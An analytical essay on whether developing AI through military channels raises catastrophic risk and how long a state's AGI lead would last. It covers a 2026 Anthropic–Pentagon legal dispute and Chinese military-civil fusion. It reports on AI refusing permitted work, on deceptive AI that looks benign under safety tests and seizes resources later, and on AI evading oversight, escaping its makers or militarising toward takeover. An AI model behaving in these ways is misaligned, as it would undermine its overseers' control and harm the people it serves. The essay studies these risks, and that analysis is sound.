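# Does militarising AI make catastrophe more likely, and how long would one state's lead last?

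## What are the two claims, and what do their terms mean?

Armed forces have funded research on artificial intelligence (AI) since the early days of computing, and many states now buy, adapt or commission AI for work ranging from supply planning to cyberwarfare. Two claims recur in writing on AI and security. The first is that advanced AI would be more dangerous if it were developed through military channels than if it were developed some other way. "Military channels" here means any route by which armed forces shape the technology, from a purchase order to a secret laboratory. The second is that once any state has AI as capable as skilled people, its rivals will have it soon afterwards. Both claims affect how much haste a government can justify. A government that thinks the first state with such AI will dominate the world will accept risks it would refuse if it expected rivals to catch up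 soon.

The claims grew out of a small literature that compared AI with the atomic bomb. Shulman discussed how the two differ in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). At the time, opponents of regulation argued that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any attempt to slow AI down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014) and suggested that governments would probably try to nationalise any project they thought close to a breakthrough. Turchin and Denkenberger predicted in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018) that national defence and AI development would merge, and that AI developed in a defence setting would improve faster but with distorted values.

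### The terms

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Writers set different standards for it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require it to match "the most competent humans" at most cognitive tasks, whereas Shulman wrote of programs at least as capable as skilled humans. The choice of definition could change the date AGI arrives by years, and a rival's lag is measured from that date. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They also cite academics who think AGI is already here.

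Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly all cognitive tasks. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be quick if it happens through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and the improved systems then do that research better. It might also be slow. As Rendall and colleagues note, sceptics point out that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything.

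Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, including in situations its training did not cover, which is the hard part. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) observed that a system could appear benevolent during safety tests, when it is weak, and do great harm later, when it is powerful. They reasoned that more resources and better defences help with almost any goal, so even a system with ordinary aims could have reason to seize them once it can. Alignment also does not require the developers' aims to be good. Turchin and Denkenberger expect that the owners of an AI perfectly aligned with them would probably use it to seek world domination.

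Loss of control has several definitions in current use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, applies the term to general-purpose AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Such a system needs capabilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans, and a propensity to use them in that way. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but experts disagree widely about how likely it is. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same wording because it limits the term to catastrophic cases. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines the term more broadly, so that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it if AI disrupts enough of what they depend on. Comparing military and civilian development requires a narrower definition, in which AI systems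 act against their operators' intentions and nobody can correct or stop them, because the broader one would count almost any upheaval caused by AI as a loss of control.

A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The holder could be a state, a company or an AI system, and it can have the advantage without using it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, imagines a project that could take over the world but instead helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

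The last term, "dangerous", refers to catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of a great-power war, a permanent seizure of power or the loss of human control over AI. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, instead set a threshold of at least one million deaths across several regions of the world, within minutes to several years. That threshold suits the study of nuclear war, one of their main subjects, but it would exclude a permanent takeover that killed few people. Shulman and Armstrong name permanent totalitarianism as one possible result of a national monopoly on advanced AI.

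### Five degrees of military involvement

Public debate about military AI focuses on autonomous weapons, which are only a small part of the subject. Maas and colleagues stress that "military AI" has no single use, and that many near-term applications will be mundane, in logistics, training and maintenance. Shulman and Armstrong add that drones do little to upset the balance between leading powers, since a state that is slightly behind can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They worried about how quickly advanced AI might produce new military technology of every kind. It is therefore more useful to ask how far an armed force is involved in developing AI, which is a matter of degree.

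A military is least involved in AI when it buys a commercial model unchanged. For example, an army might license the same language model that a bank uses, with the same training and the same rules from its maker, and have it summarise supply reports. Calling this AI "militarised" describes how the army uses it.

A military customer can go further and set conditions on the maker, for instance by insisting that the company lift its own restrictions on certain uses. The dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the government has called its Department of Defense since September 2025, is one example. Such conditions change the rules for using the model and the maker's power to refuse, even if the model itself stays the same.

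Adapting a model for military tasks changes the model itself. A navy might start with an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. The navy might then train it further on intelligence reports and targeting manuals. The resulting model can do things the original civilian model could not do or would have refused to do.

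A government can also direct private development, influencing which capabilities arrive first and how fast, while people outside the government do much of the work. The United States tried something similar in the 1980s with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which Maas and colleagues describe as a ten-year, $1 billion effort to achieve full machine intelligence. It fell well short of that goal but advanced the field. "Militarised" here refers to the direction of research, and some of the products may be civilian.

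The state is most heavily involved when it runs a secret project of its own. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In such a project the state employs or commands the researchers, classifies their results and decides alone when to use them, so "militarised" describes the entire institution. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It is hard to know from outside whether some state already runs a secret one, because public knowledge of clandestine military projects lags by many years, as Turchin and Denkenberger remark.

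A state's degree of militarisation can change. Turchin and Denkenberger think that government agencies may seize civilian research once its military value becomes clear, as happened at the start of the Manhattan Project. An essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, also expects governments to dominate AI development eventually. It cites the view of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that once governments get serious about AI, they "are likely to out-resource any private company". The essay allows for exceptions, such as a breakthrough so sudden that it comes before anyone realises what is happening.

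### The first claim: more dangerous than what?

"More dangerous" is a comparison, but people who make the claim often don't say what they are comparing with. A secret military laboratory may look reckless compared with a patient international project, but careful compared with a start-up racing to market. Both the laboratory and the start-up will look bad compared with a world that waits twenty years.

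The most informative comparison is between AI that reaches the world through military channels and equally capable AI that arrives through competing companies under ordinary law. Capability needs to be held fixed because armed forces will take most interest in systems that are already powerful, so military involvement and danger would tend to occur together even if military involvement did not cause the danger. However, military funding may make AI of a given capability arrive sooner, leaving less time for alignment work, and a comparison that also fixed the arrival date would hide this effect.

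Military involvement could add to the danger through four mechanisms, and they do not all operate at the same degree of involvement.

One risk is that training a model to deceive, attack or select targets may also affect its behaviour in settings unrelated to war. This risk arises only when someone builds or adapts a model for military purposes, so an army that licenses an unmodified model to summarise its supply reports does not create it.

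The institution's habits are a separate mechanism. Secrecy may keep out critics who would have found a fault, and bad news may move slowly up a chain of command, but armed forces also have long experience of handling explosives. Maas and colleagues write that many militaries deploying AI still lack clear ethics or safety standards in their procurement and internal development. That is a reason for concern, but it does not show that companies do better. This mechanism matters most in a secret state project, where the state's habits replace those of a company.

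The third mechanism, concentration of power, could cause harm even if a system did exactly what its commanders wanted. The harm would come from having so few commanders, with little anyone else could do to stop them. Successful alignment would, if anything, make this danger worse, because commanders with a perfectly obedient system would not need to persuade soldiers and officials to go along.

Finally, there is the race between states, in which rivals react to each other. Shulman and Armstrong describe it as a collective action problem in which the winner gets the benefits of being first, but an accident would threaten everyone. Each competitor therefore has reason to give up more safety than all of them together would choose. Rendall and colleagues add the risk that fear of a shift in the balance of power could lead to war. Even the lightest involvement can start a race, because a rival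 government responds to what it believes the other side is doing, and a contract for harmless software may alarm it as much as one for dangerous software.

A person can therefore consistently accept the first claim on one of these grounds and reject it on another. For example, they might think that military training has little effect on a model's character but that a military race is the most likely cause of catastrophe.

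### The second claim: a short lag

The lag is the time between one state reaching a level of technology and a rival reaching it. The second claim is that the lag will be short for AGI. Kokotajlo summarises the reasoning well, though he argues against the conclusion people draw from it. On this reasoning, progress is continuous and spread over many projects, and trade and theft carry it from one project to another, so the leader always has competitors who are only slightly less powerful. The reasoning has three premises.

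The first premise is that several states have the chips, electricity and researchers needed to build AGI. The number of serious contenders greatly affects how long the leader stays ahead. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams succeed at random moments within a single year, about eight hours will separate the first from the second. They concede that most such teams work on narrow AI, which handles only specific tasks. On the same assumptions, the average gap would be about a month with ten teams and four months with two. These results depend mostly on the one-year window, which is also an assumption. With a window of ten years, two teams would finish on average more than three years apart.

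Second, knowledge has to spread, which it can do through publications, researchers who change employers, and spies. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. But spies shorten a lag without eliminating it. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb.

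The third premise is that the leader does not turn its temporary lead into a lasting one. It could do so if its AI speeds up its own research so much that followers never catch up, or if it uses its lead to sabotage, disarm or coerce the states behind it. In either case, the claim would fail even if several states were capable and secrets leaked.

Even a short lag may coincide with a large capability gap, which is how much more the leader can do than the follower at one moment. Shulman and Armstrong note that rivals who trail by only a few months may be many technological generations behind. Roughly, if progress runs *r* times faster than usual, a follower with a lag of *L* years lacks *r* × *L* years of ordinary progress. A six-month lag then equals five years of ordinary progress at ten times the usual speed and fifty years at a hundred times.

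Estimates of how large a lead would be decisive are guesses. Kokotajlo suggests that during the industrial era a thirty-year lead would have let a great power conquer the rest of the world, and he supports this with the rate at which new warships made old fleets obsolete. If progress were ten times as fast as it was then, the equivalent lead would be three years, and at a hundred times it would be about four months. He presents this as an argument by analogy and says that he is not a historian. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in his series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's superiority over Iraq in the Gulf War. People who agree that the lag will be about a year may therefore disagree about whether a year is short.

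How quickly a rival catches up doesn't account for every gap either. A rival could match the leader's best model on the day of its release but own only a tenth as many chips to run it on. Its lag would be zero, yet it could run only a tenth as many copies.

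## How do states and militaries put pressure on AI developers?

A government that wants an AI company's technology can buy it, attach conditions to the purchase, shut the company out of other business, compel the company by law, or build the technology itself. In 2026 the United States used or threatened to use the first four methods on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use, and the dispute that followed produced a public record of emails, sworn declarations and two long judgments about what an armed force may demand from a developer.

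### Contracts and terms of use

Anthropic and the U.S. Department of War began on good terms. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out their history. American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The Department's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 the company won an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Google and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling that month, and OpenAI had won one in June.

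A contract of this kind also determines which of the developer's civilian safeguards apply to military use. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity as it happens, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the second layer is only a monitor that scores prompts for risk. It cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Department's usage policy was also looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two prohibitions and could not see what the Department typed.

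In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Department began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's generative AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause that let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, turned this demand into general policy on 9 January 2026 with his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He rejected "utopian idealism" in favour of "hard-nosed realism" and ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every contract through which the Department buys AI services. He also wanted the Department to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He openly accepted the trade-off at the centre of the first claim, judging that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect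 alignment.

Under the clause, only the law limits what the customer may do, and Anthropic argued that the law was not ready. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, from December 2025 to March 2026. The company said that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had never considered, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Claude was not yet reliable enough, and a mistake could kill people. Amodei offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier if it wanted one.

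Hegseth gave the Department's answer at a meeting on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), the only group to file a brief for the government in the appeal, developed the same argument. Joel Thayer of AFPI said that a company may decline the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and a commander needs to know before an operation starts which tools will work. It would be stronger if Anthropic had imposed its limits without warning during an operation, but the two prohibitions had been in the Department's terms from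 the beginning, and Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other say over operations.

The meeting ended with an ultimatum that Anthropic accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Otherwise, Hegseth would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use emergency economic powers to force it to comply. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

Other laboratories took the business. xAI had already accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. OpenAI accepted the same wording, but said that existing law, as cited in the contract, and its own safeguards would rule out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in the deal was "safety theater". His verdict needs discounting because he was describing a competitor on the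 day he lost a customer, but the companies did disagree about whether the law and technical controls were enough, as OpenAI held, or whether the contract needed an explicit ban, as Anthropic wanted. Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in their personal capacities, supported Anthropic in a brief listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

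One company's refusal therefore did little to limit what the military could do with AI. It changed who supplied the AI and on what terms, roughly as one would expect when several firms sell similar products to one very large buyer.

### Exclusion from the supply chain

On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Governments normally reserve that label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

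A state can put much more pressure on an AI developer by excluding it than by buying from it. The Department's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, whereas the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions" of dollars in 2026 alone. More than a hundred worried business customers contacted the company. Contractors that sell to the Pentagon had to consider whether using Claude was worth the trouble, even for unrelated work such as their accounts. The damage may have been smaller than Anthropic feared, since it went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). However, a court had blocked the broadest measures within a month, so the valuation is a poor guide to the damage they would have caused.

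Michael made the Department's case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also said that the company had demanded a role in approving operations and grown hostile in the press, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies that operation as the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January, based on media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court.

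Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its evidence was that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot reach it, alter it or switch it off. Changing Claude's behaviour means training a new model, and the Department and its cloud providers test every new model before they approve it. As for the approval role, Michael later explained that Anthropic had offered to let the Department telephone for an exception to one of its two prohibitions. He described this as a demand for control, though Anthropic was offering a way around its own limits. A real-time phone call would admittedly be awkward to depend on in combat. Amodei had told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection to the operation.

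The company sued in two courts on 9 March because the 2018 Act sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. On 26 March Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes the appeals court's reasoning that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company mattered less than keeping judges from managing the military's supply of AI during a war. The United States was by then fighting Iran, and the Pentagon used Claude to support those operations even after the talks had failed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker.

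### The ruling for Anthropic

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had misapplied section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. In her view, a supplier arguing openly about contract terms does not fit that description.

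Lin based much of her reasoning on what officials did. In the same week, Hegseth threatened both to label Anthropic a danger and to treat it as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Weeks later, several agencies were working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Lin could not reconcile any of this with a real fear of sabotage. By the time of her ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining justification was the Department's statement that it did not trust the company.

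She did not order the military to buy anything. Both sides agreed that the Department could choose any supplier, and Anthropic had offered to leave quietly.

### The ruling for the Department

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252 but that FASCSA is broader, covering the risk that "any person", adversary or not, may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but wrote that only its actions matter under that definition.

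The argument about training follows from this reading of "manipulate", and it matters more for AI safety than the rest of the case. The court accepted that Anthropic has no remote switch. But the Department will eventually need new versions of the model, and Anthropic shapes each of these in training, including what the model will refuse to do. The company itself says it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent tasks it does not want done, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On this reading, training a model to refuse therefore counts as manipulating its function. Katsas called such manipulation a "certainty", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters'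 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

This reasoning has a gap. The two disputed prohibitions were contractual, and Lin had found that nothing in Claude Gov enforced them. The best example of a model refusing a government agency's work came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem when it learned of it. The majority could answer that a company with strong views about a use might train them into the next version, and that testing might miss it. But that is equally possible for every other supplier, because every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The difference was that Anthropic's competitors had signed the clause.

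Henderson made a related objection in her dissent. She concluded that "manipulate" means something deceptive because the statute lists it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She warned that, on the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic must also accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, extends the point beyond AI, suggesting that a haulage company that refuses to send drivers into a war zone without protection might also be a supply chain risk.

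The two courts' disagreement about free speech has less to do with the statutes and more to do with how they interpreted the same events. Lin concluded that officials acted because Anthropic had criticised them in public, citing Hegseth's post about the company's "arrogance" and Michael's complaints about the press. Katsas concluded that they acted because Anthropic had rejected a contract term the Department considered essential. Both motives were probably present, since the refusal and the criticism came from the same people in the same week. But Lin's explanation better fits the ban on all commercial dealings, while Katsas's better fits a decision to remove Claude from military systems. This partly matches what each court was reviewing. Lin was reviewing the social media announcements as well as a formal designation, and the appeals court was reviewing only a formal designation.

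The courts also disagreed about whether the Department's failure to give proper notice mattered. The D.C. Circuit called any error harmless, because Anthropic had been able to respond afterwards and its response had changed nobody's mind. Lin held that the errors in her case did matter.

Both sides in this dispute based arguments on the unreliability of current AI. Anthropic said that Claude was too unpredictable to be trusted with lethal decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that, at the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with distrust of the vendor, might be enough to justify keeping Claude out. If models are that unpredictable, removing one vendor's restrictions does not make another vendor's model dependable.

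The surviving exclusion is narrower than the one Hegseth announced. According to Mondaq (2026), a note advising contractors, it applies only to work on particular military contracts, and only once a contracting officer gives written direction. A company can sell to the Department and still use Claude elsewhere. But under the note's interpretation of the decision, ordinary training, guardrails and usage terms can all qualify as manipulation. A developer that wants military customers now has a legal reason to train the models it sells them to refuse less often, or to build them separate models. How such training affects a model's behaviour elsewhere is a separate, experimental question.

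On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic's petition objected to "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the full court, as Foretek (2026) reported for Law360. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive.

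That same day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He said its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. But the account of the case in RedState, a site friendly to the administration, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had permitted.

### Compulsory powers

A government can also order a company to act. The emergency power Hegseth mentioned on 24 February was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require firms to put government orders first. He said he might use it to obtain Claude without the two restrictions, but he never did. No court has decided whether the Act could force a company to retrain a model, rather than just sell the one it has. The threat still changed the negotiation, because a supplier that can refuse a contract has some bargaining power, and the Act would remove it.

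In June the government did use compulsion, but in the opposite direction, to restrict access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic had released Fable, a heavily safeguarded version of Mythos, to the general public. According to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, officials learned of a way around some of the safeguards and demanded that the company withdraw the model. When it did not, the government used its export-control powers to bar all foreigners from Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, so it shut off both models for everyone. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) dates the order to three days after Fable's 9 June release, while the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* dates it to 21 June. The Examiner article also calls the order legally dubious, because a law about exports had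 stopped Americans from using an American product at home.

In February the state objected that Anthropic's models had too many restrictions, and in June it objected that one of them had too few restrictions that worked. These objections are compatible if the state wants to decide who may use a powerful model and for what. They are hard to reconcile with the simpler idea that state pressure always makes developers less careful.

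### State programmes, and plans that sound like them

The most ambitious proposal for a state programme comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its first recommendation in 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like" AI programme, but the details were closer to ordinary industrial policy. Congress would authorise the executive to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department would give AI the highest priority for supplies. This level of military involvement amounts to directing private development, and a secret laboratory would need more than the Commission asked for. Critics complained that the Commission had offered little evidence of a Chinese AGI programme to race against.

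Trump's executive order launching the Genesis Mission in November 2025 also compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but it set up a computing platform for scientific research under the Department of Energy, with private partners.

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report, so its findings are due in early 2027. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests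 that the White House sees superintelligence as a matter of security before commerce or science.

Renaming the Department of Defense changed very little by itself. The statutes still use the title Secretary of Defense, and Hegseth would have had the same powers over suppliers under the old name. A less noticed reorganisation in August 2025, together with the January clause on lawful use, did more than the new names to change what the Department asks of developers. The reorganisation placed the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had just signed the agreements with the four laboratories, under Michael's authority. The official in charge of acquiring new technology quickly therefore also oversaw the office that bought AI, and he later negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the case against it.

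### China

Americans who argue for haste usually assume that China has already solved the problem of getting civilian technology to its armed forces. They have in mind military-civil fusion (also called civil-military fusion), a policy under which companies, universities and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) are supposed to share technology, people and facilities. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and became chair of a new commission to oversee it in 2017. The State Council's national AI plan, published that year, aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030 and listed fusion among its main tasks.

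The Chinese government has wide legal powers over companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to assist intelligence work, and the Communist Party has committees inside many large firms. No Chinese developer has fought the PLA in open court as Anthropic fought the Pentagon. Chinese developers may never refuse the PLA, or they may refuse in private and lose. Either way, outsiders have no comparable record of what the PLA demands and what it gets.

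Purchasing records are the best substitute. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, searched more than 66,000 PLA procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. Later research from the same centre, on contracts from 2023 and 2024, found that state-owned firms and defence institutes still dominated the sector, while newer companies and universities were gaining ground. The records include only contracts that the PLA chose to publish, so the most sensitive work is probably missing. The published contracts look less like a command economy than the term "military-civil fusion" suggests, because the PLA advertises for what it wants and private firms bid for the work, much as they do in the United States.

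The PLA can use some AI models without a contract with the developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, and Reuters reported in 2025 that military buyers had begun to use tenders to request systems built on them. A developer that releases a model's weights cannot impose a clause about autonomous weapons on an army that has downloaded them, and a foreign army can download them as easily as the army of the developer's own country. Researchers with links to the PLA had earlier adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

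It is less clear that Beijing directs a race to AGI. Several Chinese developers say that AGI is their goal, among them DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The state has spent heavily on domestic chips, and in 2025 it reportedly restricted foreign travel by some of DeepSeek's staff, perhaps because it considered their knowledge strategic. But at a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi emphasised self-reliance and practical applications. The "AI Plus" plan that the State Council issued that August set targets for adoption, with AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. If the government were convinced that the first state to reach AGI would dominate the world, it would probably set targets for something other than adoption.

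The public record shows Beijing pushing for AI adoption and independence from foreign suppliers, but it does not show a Chinese counterpart to the project the American commission proposed. This evidence cannot rule out a secret programme, and official priorities can change quickly.

### Companies that invoke China

Companies also put pressure on governments, often citing China. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones faced copyright limits, the race would be "effectively over". It asked for a favourable reading of copyright law and relief from US state regulation of AI, both of which would have helped its business whatever China did. Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies in November 2024, days after news that PLA-linked researchers had adapted the model, and argued that the United States and its allies would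 benefit if American open models became the global standard.

Anthropic has made its own version of the argument. In January 2025 Amodei urged the US government to tighten controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, so that democracies would stay ahead. Such controls would also hold back Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic. The commercial interest in each of these cases makes a company's word weak evidence for the claim about China, though it doesn't make the claim false. This is especially so where the company is better placed than its audience to know how close the competition is.

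The aim of keeping America ahead in AI has been used to argue both for and against safety restrictions. The Department wanted Anthropic's restrictions removed so that American forces could use the best models for any lawful purpose. In October 2026 Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, and other former security officials asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that one argument put to the court was that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

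## Does adapting AI to military purposes make the system itself less safe?

The appeals court's ruling gives developers a reason to train models that refuse less. A government could go further by training a model on its intelligence files or connecting it to weapons. Some writers think changes like these would make the AI itself more dangerous, no matter who used it.

Turchin and Denkenberger made the most detailed case that adapting AI to military purposes makes it less safe. They had in mind an AI that improves itself until it can compete for control of the world, which would be far more capable than a chatbot that summarises supply reports. Several steps of their argument could still apply to less capable systems.

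### How a military origin might distort an AI's values

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that the first very powerful AI will probably have willing human partners, because an AI needs help while it is still weak. An AI that rebelled early would have to escape from its makers and improve itself at the same time. These tasks conflict, because escaping favours a small, agile program that watches the outside world, whereas self-improvement takes a larger program and long periods of attention to its own workings. An AI whose makers support it has fewer enemies and can get help if it breaks down. Partners who want power over the outside world, rather than answers to exotic mathematical problems, are most likely to be military. Armed forces can also spend heavily on a promising field once they notice it, as they did with rockets and computers in the 1940s.

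They also write that military AI always has some part of humanity as its enemy. If one system existed to kill everyone outside group A and a rival system existed to kill everyone inside it, the two together would be equivalent to a single system built to kill everyone.

Finally, they expect the means to replace the ends. An AI will tend to reuse methods that need few resources and that it has already tested, so one that is better at violence than at negotiation will probably choose violence. It might also keep preparing for war after winning, since another enemy could always appear, and never return to the good its makers intended. They compare this to the Soviet Union, which claimed to put workers first but spent heavily on its armed forces instead.

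The point about resources looks weaker now than it did in 2018. As Anthropic's case showed, a leading developer can have far more to lose in civilian business than in military contracts. Turchin and Denkenberger said that the commercial sector was ahead, but they expected governments to seize its work later, which could still happen. A company that earns money from an AI will also help it, by keeping it running, fixing it and improving it. The argument therefore gives a good reason to expect the first very powerful AI to have human helpers, but a poor reason to expect them to be soldiers.

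The claim about targets applies more to a system that selects targets than to one that orders spare parts. Even for target selection, the example of group A works only if each side wants every member of the other dead, and Turchin and Denkenberger concede that the real world is more complex. States at war usually want the other side to give up, and the laws of war protect civilians and soldiers who surrender. An AI that had learned its government's war aims correctly would have learned these limits too. A more realistic danger is that it learns the aims badly and, for instance, still treats people as enemies after a ceasefire.

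Turchin and Denkenberger also make a broader claim, that any self-improving AI would militarise if its goals had no limits in space or time. Rivals could prevent it from reaching such goals, so it would need the means to defeat them. The same would be true of a benevolent AI, because it would have to protect people from other AIs. If the claim is true, an AI built to run hospitals would end up armed too, and a military origin would matter only if it made the AI militarise sooner or had a lasting effect on its values. But the claim covers only AIs with unlimited goals, and nobody has shown that present models have them. An AI that faced no serious rival would also have less need of weapons.

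Turchin and Denkenberger support the claim about a lasting mark with analogies to institutions, such as arms industries that lobby for military action. But these industries lobby because people's incomes depend on them, and a model has no income to protect. A simpler version of the claim, which needs no analogy, is that training a model to do one harmful thing may make it more likely to do others. Researchers have been testing this since 2025.

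### Narrow training that spreads

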